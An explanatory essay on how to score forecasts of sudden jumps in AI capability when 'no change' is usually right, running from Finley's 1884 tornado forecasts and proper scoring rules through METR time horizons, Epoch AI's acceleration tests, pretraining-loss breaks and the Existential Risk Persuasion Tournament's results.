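# Scoring forecasts of sudden jumps in AI capability when "no change" is usually right

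## Why can a forecaster who always says "no" look best?

A forecast of sudden AI progress is a prediction that some measured ability of AI systems will depart from its earlier trend by more than an amount fixed in advance. Such a departure, or jump, can be a single step or a lasting change in the rate of progress. If jumps are uncommon, someone who always predicts "no jump" will usually be right, but will be wrong when a warning would have been most useful. Telling skill from luck in this setting is a problem in forecast verification, the study of how well forecasts match outcomes. Meteorologists faced the same problem with tornado forecasts in 1884, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from the argument that followed.

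### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. Twice a day he declared conditions in each district favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results for March to May into one table:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
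|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the share of forecasts that came true. Over the whole season, that share was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after the paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have done better without studying the weather. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote an August 1884 letter to *Science*, signed only "G.", whose writer credited much the same feat to "an ignoramus in tornado studies".

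The top row of the table shows that Finley's tornado warnings were right 28 times and wrong 72 times, so replacing them all with "no tornado" would have lost him 28 correct forecasts and gained him 72. Any warning with less than an even chance of coming true lowers the expected percentage correct, and for an event this rare, nearly every sensible warning has less than an even chance. Yet the warnings carried a good deal of information, since a tornado followed 28% of them and 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts. Ebert and Milne calculate that Finley scored about fifteen times as many hits as he could have expected from placing his 100 warnings at random.

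### Two measures that give "always no" nothing

Gilbert's objection was that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. His first remedy was to leave the 2,680 correct "no" forecasts out of the count and divide the hits by all the cases in which a tornado was forecast, or occurred, or both:

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228

Someone who never forecasts a tornado has no hits and scores zero. Gilbert also adjusted the score because a few hits come by luck. A hundred warnings scattered at random over these 2,803 occasions would hit about 1.8 tornadoes on average (100 × 51 / 2,803). Subtracting these lucky hits from both the top and the bottom of the fraction lowers Finley's score slightly, to 0.216.

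The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce took another route that November. Suppose that a fraction *i* of the forecasts came from an infallible forecaster and the rest from someone who calls tornadoes at random. The infallible part catches its share of the tornadoes and raises no false alarms. The random part says "tornado" equally often before tornadoes and before quiet weather. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate therefore cancels the guesswork and leaves *i*:

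28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

On this reading, Finley did as well as someone who consults an oracle a little over half the time and guesses the rest of the time. "Always no" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and "always a tornado" scores 1 − 1 = 0. "Always a tornado" also scores zero on Gilbert's corrected measure, so on both measures, always forecasting a tornado scores no better than never forecasting one.

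The same table scores 0.22 on Gilbert's corrected measure and 0.52 on Peirce's because the two treat false alarms differently. Peirce's measure divides them by the 2,752 quiet occasions, so they barely affect the score, while Gilbert's sets them against the much smaller number of hits and misses. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms, his score would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.50 on Peirce's measure and from 0.22 to 0.13 on Gilbert's. Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only measure in the literature fit for rare and severe events. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, cautions that for rare events it depends too heavily on the hit rate. Which of them is right depends partly on how much harm a false alarm does, and the table doesn't show that.

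### From yes and no to probabilities

Finley could forecast only "tornado" or "no tornado." In 1890 Nichols, another participant in the debate, argued that forecasts should include the degree of certainty, since a chance of a destructive gale can justify a warning when the same chance of rain would not. In the table below, *p* is the stated probability of an event and *o* is the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule uses *p* and *o* to calculate a penalty, so lower scores are better.

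| Term | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | events / comparable cases | Finley's tornadoes: 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Calibration | among cases given probability *p*, events / cases ≈ *p* | rain falls on 3 of the 10 days given a 30% chance |
| Brier score | (*p* − *o*)² | a forecast of 10% costs 0.81 if the event happens, 0.01 if not |
| Logarithmic score | −ln(probability given to what happened) | a forecast of 10% costs 2.30 if the event happens, 0.11 if not |
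| Proper scoring rule | expected penalty is lowest when the stated *p* equals the believed *p* | with a belief of 10%, the expected Brier score is 0.09 for saying 10%, 0.10 for saying 0% |
| Skill score | 1 − (forecaster's penalty / reference forecast's penalty) | 0.15 against a reference of 0.20 gives 0.25 |

Propriety is the least intuitive of these and matters most here. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines a scoring rule as proper if, when outcomes follow the forecaster's belief, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the one that states that belief. Many natural-looking rules fail this test, including one that uses the plain distance between *p* and *o* instead of its square. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 for saying so and 0.10 for saying 0%. The rule therefore rewards forecasters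 for saying 0% whenever they think an event is less likely than not, which is Finley's problem with probabilities instead of yes-or-no forecasts.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the squared version to stop this sort of gaming. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) showed that a forecaster with no ability to tell one day from another does best by stating the base rate every time, and does worse by naming the most common outcome. Calibration is separate from this ability, since a forecaster who always states the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone when to worry. A forecaster who has the ability can also be poorly calibrated. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, the forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones but were far too confident. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions they gave a chance below 20%, but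 on only half of those they gave 80% or more.

The same rules can score Finley's forecasts if we turn his words into probabilities. We can treat them as certainties, 100% for "tornado" and 0% for "no tornado", or use how often a tornado followed each forecast, 28% and 0.85%.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% every time ("never") | 0.0182 | infinite |
| 1.8% every time (the base rate) | 0.0179 | 0.091 |
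| Finley, read as 100% or 0% | 0.0339 | infinite |
| Finley, restated as 28% or 0.85% | 0.0153 | 0.068 |

Read as certainties, Finley's forecasts have nearly twice the Brier score of "never". Restated as probabilities, they have the best score in the table, although they sort the days in exactly the same way. Their skill score against the base rate is 1 − 0.0153 / 0.0179, or about 0.14. This somewhat overstates Finley's skill, because nobody knew the figures of 28% and 0.85% until the season was over. Still, the warnings already contained the information, and the yes-or-no format hid it. The infinite entries arise because the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a single tornado after a forecast of 0% makes it infinite. The Brier score, however, barely separates "never" from the base rate, and this weakness grows as events become rarer.

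A skill score also depends on the reference forecast in its denominator, which is the simple forecast that a skilled person ought to beat. Gilbert and Peirce both used random guessing. The Joint Working Group considers chance a poor choice in most cases and prefers the long-run average or persistence, meaning no change from the latest observation. The long-run average can be taken from the forecast period itself or from earlier records. In one of Brier's examples, rain fell on three days out of ten, and ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no event. Saying 30% every day would have scored 0.42, but a forecaster could know the 30% only afterwards. If past climate records had given 20%, saying that every day would have scored 0.44. Skill is 0.55 against the first reference and 0.57 against the second. As Murphy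 remarks, the hindsight version gives no credit for noticing that the period was going to be unusual. This matters when forecasting a break with the past, because most of the task is noticing that one is coming.

### Three meanings of "no change"

The meaning of a "nothing happens" forecast is obvious for tornadoes, but not for a quantity that grows every month. People who report that "persistence wins" may mean any of three forecasts. Level persistence is the forecast that a quantity will stay at its last known value. Trend persistence is the forecast that it will keep changing at its past rate. The status-quo answer applies to yes-or-no questions and is the forecast that the event will not happen by the deadline.

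The time horizon of AI models shows how far apart these can be. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model completes half the time. They put it at about 50 minutes for the best models of March 2025, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By mid-January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Suppose that someone had asked on that day for a "no change" forecast for the end of the year:

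| Meaning of "no change" | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Level persistence | 5 hours |
| Trend persistence, doubling every 7 months | about 16 hours |
| Trend persistence, doubling every 3.5 months | about 49 hours |
| Status-quo answer to "Will it pass 10 hours?" | no |
| Status-quo answer to "Will it pass 40 hours?" | no |

The 3.5-month doubling time is an assumption, exactly twice the pace of the original trend. In January it was unclear whether the recent pace was already faster than the long-run one, and Cotra's median guess of 24 hours made some allowance for that. Trend persistence therefore gives a different forecast for each stretch of history a person chooses to fit.

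For the same AI models, always answering "no" will score well if the question writer sets high thresholds and poorly if they set low ones. On the 10-hour question, the status-quo answer is "no", but the slow trend implies yes. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and "no" looked wrong. On the 40-hour question, "no" agrees with the slow trend and conflicts with the fast one.

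If a horizon has been doubling every seven months and keeps doing so, there has been no jump, but level persistence, which predicts that the horizon will stay where it is, will be wrong by a factor of about three after a year. Beating it shows only that a forecaster noticed the trend. The relevant reference forecast for jumps is trend persistence, which assumes the trend will continue and so never predicts a jump.

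Measurement is also uncertain here, a problem Finley mostly didn't have. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes every hour figure in the table except the first. METR (2026) found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On that evidence, the trend's slope is safer to forecast and score than its level. But more capable people may have set the human times on the harder tasks, a bias that the analysis leaves open and that could change the slope too.

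### Few jumps, high stakes

Finley's critics had 51 tornadoes to work with, but anyone judging forecasts of AI jumps will probably have far fewer events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (Sempere, 2023) describes the problem this creates for track records. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another says 0%. Until the catastrophe comes, the second has the better record, and there is about an even chance that 34 years will pass without one.

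Sempere writes that the 2% forecaster still has the poorer record when the event arrives, which holds for the day before it and, on the Brier score, usually not for the day after. Add a third forecaster, an alarmist who says 50% every year, and let the catastrophe strike in year 35:

| Forecast each year | Total Brier score, 34 quiet years | Brier score, year 35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
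| 2% | 0.014 | 0.960 | 0.974 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 0.25 | 8.75 |

The well-informed forecaster finishes just 0.026 ahead, and only because of a single year. If the judging had stopped in year 34, the complacent forecaster would have won. A judge who looked only at the year of the catastrophe would have picked the alarmist, a problem that Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

The small difference between a 0% and a 2% forecast can also matter a great deal. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the damage it would prevent is worth taking if the chance of that damage is 2%, but not if it is 0%. So a test of forecasters of AI jumps has to detect small but important differences in probability from a handful of events, against reference forecasts that will be nearly right in most years.

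## What counts as a sudden jump in AI capability, and how often do jumps happen?

To score a forecast of a jump, we first have to decide whether a jump took place. The research group AI Impacts offers one well-developed method in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). The group studied how often technologies had jumped ahead in the past, as a guide to whether AI might do so, and measured each jump by how many years early it came.

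### Jumps measured in years

The researchers took the historical record of some technical measure, such as the height of the tallest structure, and worked out its past rate of progress. They then compared each new value with that rate:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / past rate per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it happened in five years, so the jump is 95 years. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the same formula works on its logarithm.

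AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value lies well outside any plausible continuation. Robustness is a personal judgement, and the researchers judged 14 of the 39 large jumps they measured to be robust.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind those 14 jumps, found by searching 37 technological trends (the project's main page counts 38). Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The ten events also include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental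 missile.

How common such events look depends on what one divides by:

| Large, robust jumps in the AI Impacts data | |
|---|---|
| Share of trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of new data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |

About a third of the trends had such a jump at some point, but for any one trend, the chance in any one year was about one in a thousand. Neither figure is a reliable base rate for AI, because AI Impacts looked for trends that it suspected of containing a jump. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Even that bound is uncertain, since AI Impacts searched some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps there.

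Two of the case studies concerned AI, and neither showed a jump of more than ten years. One followed the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other compared AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, with results from the contest's two previous years.

But a ten-year threshold is too high for AI. If time horizons double every seven months, a model that is ten years early beats the trend by a factor of about 145,000. Where the trend predicts five-hour tasks, the model would have to manage tasks of more than 700,000 hours, or several working lifetimes. A useful threshold for AI would have to be in months, but jumps that small are hard to tell apart from measurement error. A model that is six months early beats the same trend by a factor of 1.8, which is well within the margin of error of METR's 12-hour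 estimate from early 2026.

### One ship and two trends

The *SS Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. Measured against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early. But the warships' growth looked more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity on a fixed date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Switching from the exponential to the hyperbola also removes all 17 jumps of more than ten years in the navy's own records.

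The hyperbola fits the past better, but it reached infinity in the late 1860s, about a decade after the *Great Eastern*. No ship of the 1850s, however large, could therefore have registered as much more than a decade early. According to Grace, it then took about forty years for anyone to build a ship that was larger on many measures. A reference trend can fit the past very well and still be a bad guide to what would have happened next.

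The choice of measure can matter just as much. The 1858 telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years for sending a 140-character message from New York to London. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and for those there was no jump.

### A step or a steeper slope

The AI Impacts formula is designed to detect single jumps, but several of its cases look more like the start of a faster trend. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, broke the airspeed record by a margin equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is fairly small compared with the other cases. Around the same time, though, the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at low temperatures, had both a large jump and a faster trend. A compound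 discovered in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and progress afterward was about fourteen times as fast as before.

Most of the evidence on AI concerns changes of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which the research group published in April, tested for them on four measures:

| Measure | What it tracks | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
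| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | results on many benchmarks, combined on one scale | yes |
| METR's time horizon, as a logarithm | length of software task a model completes half the time | yes |
| Combined maths index | several mathematics benchmarks | yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | no sign of it |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line through all the data, which is trend persistence. Another used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A third allowed a single breakpoint at whatever point best fit the data. The other five steepened over time, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola.

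A flexible curve will always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models only, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. It then added one more observation and repeated the process until no data remained. This procedure, called expanding-window validation, resembles real forecasting. The main score was the typical error over the next six months, a horizon Epoch AI chose in advance. To check that the ranking of curves didn't depend on a few models, the group also prepared the data in four ways and left out single observations or blocks of them.

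The pair of lines did best overall on the first three measures. The line for reasoning models started above the older trend and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data cannot establish the new growth rate. The single straight line did best on the fourth measure.

Epoch AI suggests two reasons why WeirdML V2 was the exception. Its tight limits on attempts and tools differ from the settings in which labs have recently trained their models, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and training by trial and error works well. Progress in other areas may not have changed as much.

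The test also has some hindsight that the expanding window can't remove. The window hides later data from each curve, but Epoch AI chose the eight curves in 2026. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models. The result is therefore good evidence that a jump happened, but weaker evidence that anyone could have been expected to forecast it.

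### Whose trend, and on what scale?

The 2024 speed-up also looks different lab by lab. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024 and added to since, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's speed-up, also about twofold, came in late 2025. A 2024 forecast about "the frontier" was therefore mostly a forecast about OpenAI, and a forecaster who had named Anthropic would have seen no break that year.

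METR examined the later change from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI had become 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of calculation gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a jump required the slope to double, the central estimate would fall just short, and some of the alternatives would easily qualify.

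The same data points can also support a different shape. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with various models left out. One version, which had a one-off step when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well. METR's analysis is evidence against a step with no change of slope, but a step combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out.

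All these comparisons assume that equal distances on the scale mean equal amounts of progress. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, disputes this. Epoch AI's maths and WeirdML indices use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the question's difficulty. This formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% and one from 73% to 88% as equal gains, though nothing about mathematics makes them equal. The essay adds that the ECI and time horizon trends could both have changed slope in 2024 because of some shared quirk of measurement, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems.

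*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives an example of an uneven scale. It uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard a task is for AI given how long it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. On the seven-month trend, the best models would have crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between late 2022 and late 2024, so some of their apparent progress in those years required little gain in ability.

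Uneven difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an update of METR's data, horizons have been doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models, so they grow roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The update included a separate trend for models released in 2025, when the frontier was already past the easy stretch.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

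The most disputed candidate for a jump comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The usual measure of success is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average logarithmic score when it forecasts each next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

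In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their losses and use them to inform shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values, and the last column here converts them into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token (a geometric mean):

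| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the 13 models in the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

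Techkoll also describes a METR research note of 5 December about these results. If base models suddenly began improving several times faster, measures of capability should have started rising faster too, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, including the reasoning that precedes it. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves, and the balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and its research notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

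The opposite mismatch had already happened in 2024, when a jump showed up in the capability indices but not in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on this stage at all. A forecaster would have had to watch both loss and the indices to catch both the 2024 jump and the 2026 break.

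Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a series running from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026, with a marked fall in loss at the last of them. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies measured loss on different data, so their loss levels can't be meaningfully compared.

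A rival explanation starts from that flat stretch. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the delayed progress arrived together, helped by computing power that the company had not yet used. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without insisting that it is true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

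The published numbers are at least consistent with OpenAI catching up on a backlog. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss had fallen by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, or at least 0.067 a year. If that pace had continued, loss would have reached about 0.66 by November 2026, well below the 0.76 of the model that began the run of mathematical results. A trend based on two models is weak evidence, and there was no reason to expect the early pace to last forever. Still, it shows how much of the sevenfold ratio comes from the low rate in the denominator. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep it falling quickly.

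The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the newer models use longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and uncorrected figures would make the models after 2024 look worse than they were. That would flatten the old trend and exaggerate the break. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole graph's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little test data.

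The choice of models also affects when the improvement appears. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a loss similar to the later GPT-5.5's. A series that kept only record-setting models, as Epoch AI's usual method does, would show part of the improvement a year before the supposed break.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics has a possible jump that can be measured by counting resolved problems, without fitting a curve. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis,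 perhaps the most famous of these problems.

The AI Impacts formula gives the size of this jump in years of earlier progress. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is a rate below 0.95 a year, so the 32 solutions found in half a year in 2026 equal more than 33 years of progress at the earlier rate. That makes a jump of about 33 years or more, well above the group's ten-year threshold. This result doesn't depend much on the reference trend, since even sixteen times the earlier average rate would have produced fewer than eight solutions in six months.

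Counting still needs rules about what to include and which date to use. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined a single OpenAI release from October, which covered 372 of about 4,000 problems the company had given its model. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The release therefore adds 372 to the count if every result is included, about 234 if only full solutions are, or about 156 if only results with a complete Lean proof are. All the results appeared on one day, so a chart by publication date would show a spike even if the model had found them at a steady rate.

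A count can also jump when the underlying ability grows steadily. Grace explains the 1919 jump in the transatlantic speed record this way. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete for the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were around four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Mathematical problems have a similar threshold, since a nearly finished proof doesn't count as a solution. Many problems may come within reach at about the same time, even though the underlying ability grew steadily. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump in missile speeds, and an AI forecaster might likewise look at partial results for signs that many solutions are near.

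### One curve, several verdicts

Whether the fall in OpenAI's loss counts as a sudden jump depends heavily on the definition. The table calculates the lead over the old trend by assuming that loss followed Cotra and Denain's steeper line from February 2026 onwards. Along that line, loss falls as much in one year as it would in about 7.1 years on the old trend, so the lead grows by about 6.1 years annually.

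| Definition of a jump | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at least 3 times that of 2022–2025 | 7.1 times | jump |
| Slope at least 3 times the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | at most about 2.3 times | no jump |
| At least 2 years ahead of the 2022–2025 trend by November 2026 | about 4.6 years | jump |
| At least 10 years ahead by November 2026 | about 4.6 years | no jump |
| At least 10 years ahead by the end of 2027 | over 11 years, if the slope holds | jump |
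| A matching break in the ECI | none | no jump |

Each of these definitions is defensible. The first two rows differ only in the reference trend, the third and fourth only in the threshold, and the fourth and fifth only in the window of time. The last row changes the measure. Changing the scale makes little difference here, but it can determine whether a time horizon shows a jump. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate shows no jump on a logarithmic scale, but plotted in hours it rises further and further above a straight trend line.

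Anyone who can choose among such rows after seeing the data can make either an alarmist or a sceptic right. Someone therefore has to fix the measure, scale, reference trend, threshold, window and list of eligible models before the forecasts come in. A better scoring rule can't repair a choice made afterwards. Watching many measures also makes a false break more likely. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of showing one in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

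Even with a fixed definition, the record is too short to establish how often jumps happen in AI. The ECI frontier shows one clear break, in 2024, in data that begin in March 2022. If breaks come at random and at a constant average rate, one break in a little under five years gives a 95% confidence interval for that rate of about one every 180 years to slightly more than one a year.

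## How have forecasts of AI progress done against simple rules?

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the contest and brought together experts on these subjects and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. The 172 questions ranged from the next few years to the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 had known answers, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

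### The rules beat the individuals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did better than the individuals by about one standard deviation of accuracy. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

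The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives two reasons why the rules did well. Many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" means giving the status-quo answer to a question about an event and using level persistence for a question about a quantity.

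Random error probably explains part of the gap between individuals and their median. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and a forecaster who roughly knows this says 0% half the time and 20% the other half. The expected Brier score is 0.10, the same as for someone who always says 0%, so the inconsistency cancels the benefit of the forecaster's knowledge. Averaging many such forecasts recovers the 10% and improves the expected score to 0.09. Simple rules don't have this inconsistency, which helps them most when events are rare and knowledge can improve the score only slightly.

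The institute's announcement ranks the simple rules and the forecasters but doesn't give the rules' scores, so the margin between them is unclear. The margin would also depend on how the judges turned each rule into probabilities. A prediction that carbon capture will stay at last year's level is a single number, and a proper scoring rule for quantities needs a spread around it. A narrow spread scores very well when a quantity barely moves and very badly when it jumps. Two versions of "no change" could therefore rank differently against the same forecasters.

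### The AI questions went the other way

Four of the questions with known answers concerned what AI systems could do. Three used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the fourth asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

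| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Models scored well above the forecasters' expectations on all three benchmarks. Level persistence would almost certainly have done even worse than the forecasters, since it assumes no improvement. So although "no change" beat the forecasters across the 38 questions, that result is little evidence of how they would do against it on AI alone.

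If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question about 2025, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Status-quo answer, 0% | 1 | infinite |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Coin flip, 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups scored badly, though the experts, at 8.6%, did somewhat better than the superforecasters, at 2.3%. But one event can't establish that 8.6% was the better forecast. If the two groups had given the same probabilities to 20 other events, and none had happened, the superforecasters would have scored better overall on both measures. Events with a true chance of 2.3% do sometimes happen, and the Olympiad result may have been one of them.

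The experts gave each of the four surprising outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The questions were far from independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, and anyone who underestimated that would have missed all of them. The evidence therefore favours the experts by less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that we would get by multiplying the four ratios.

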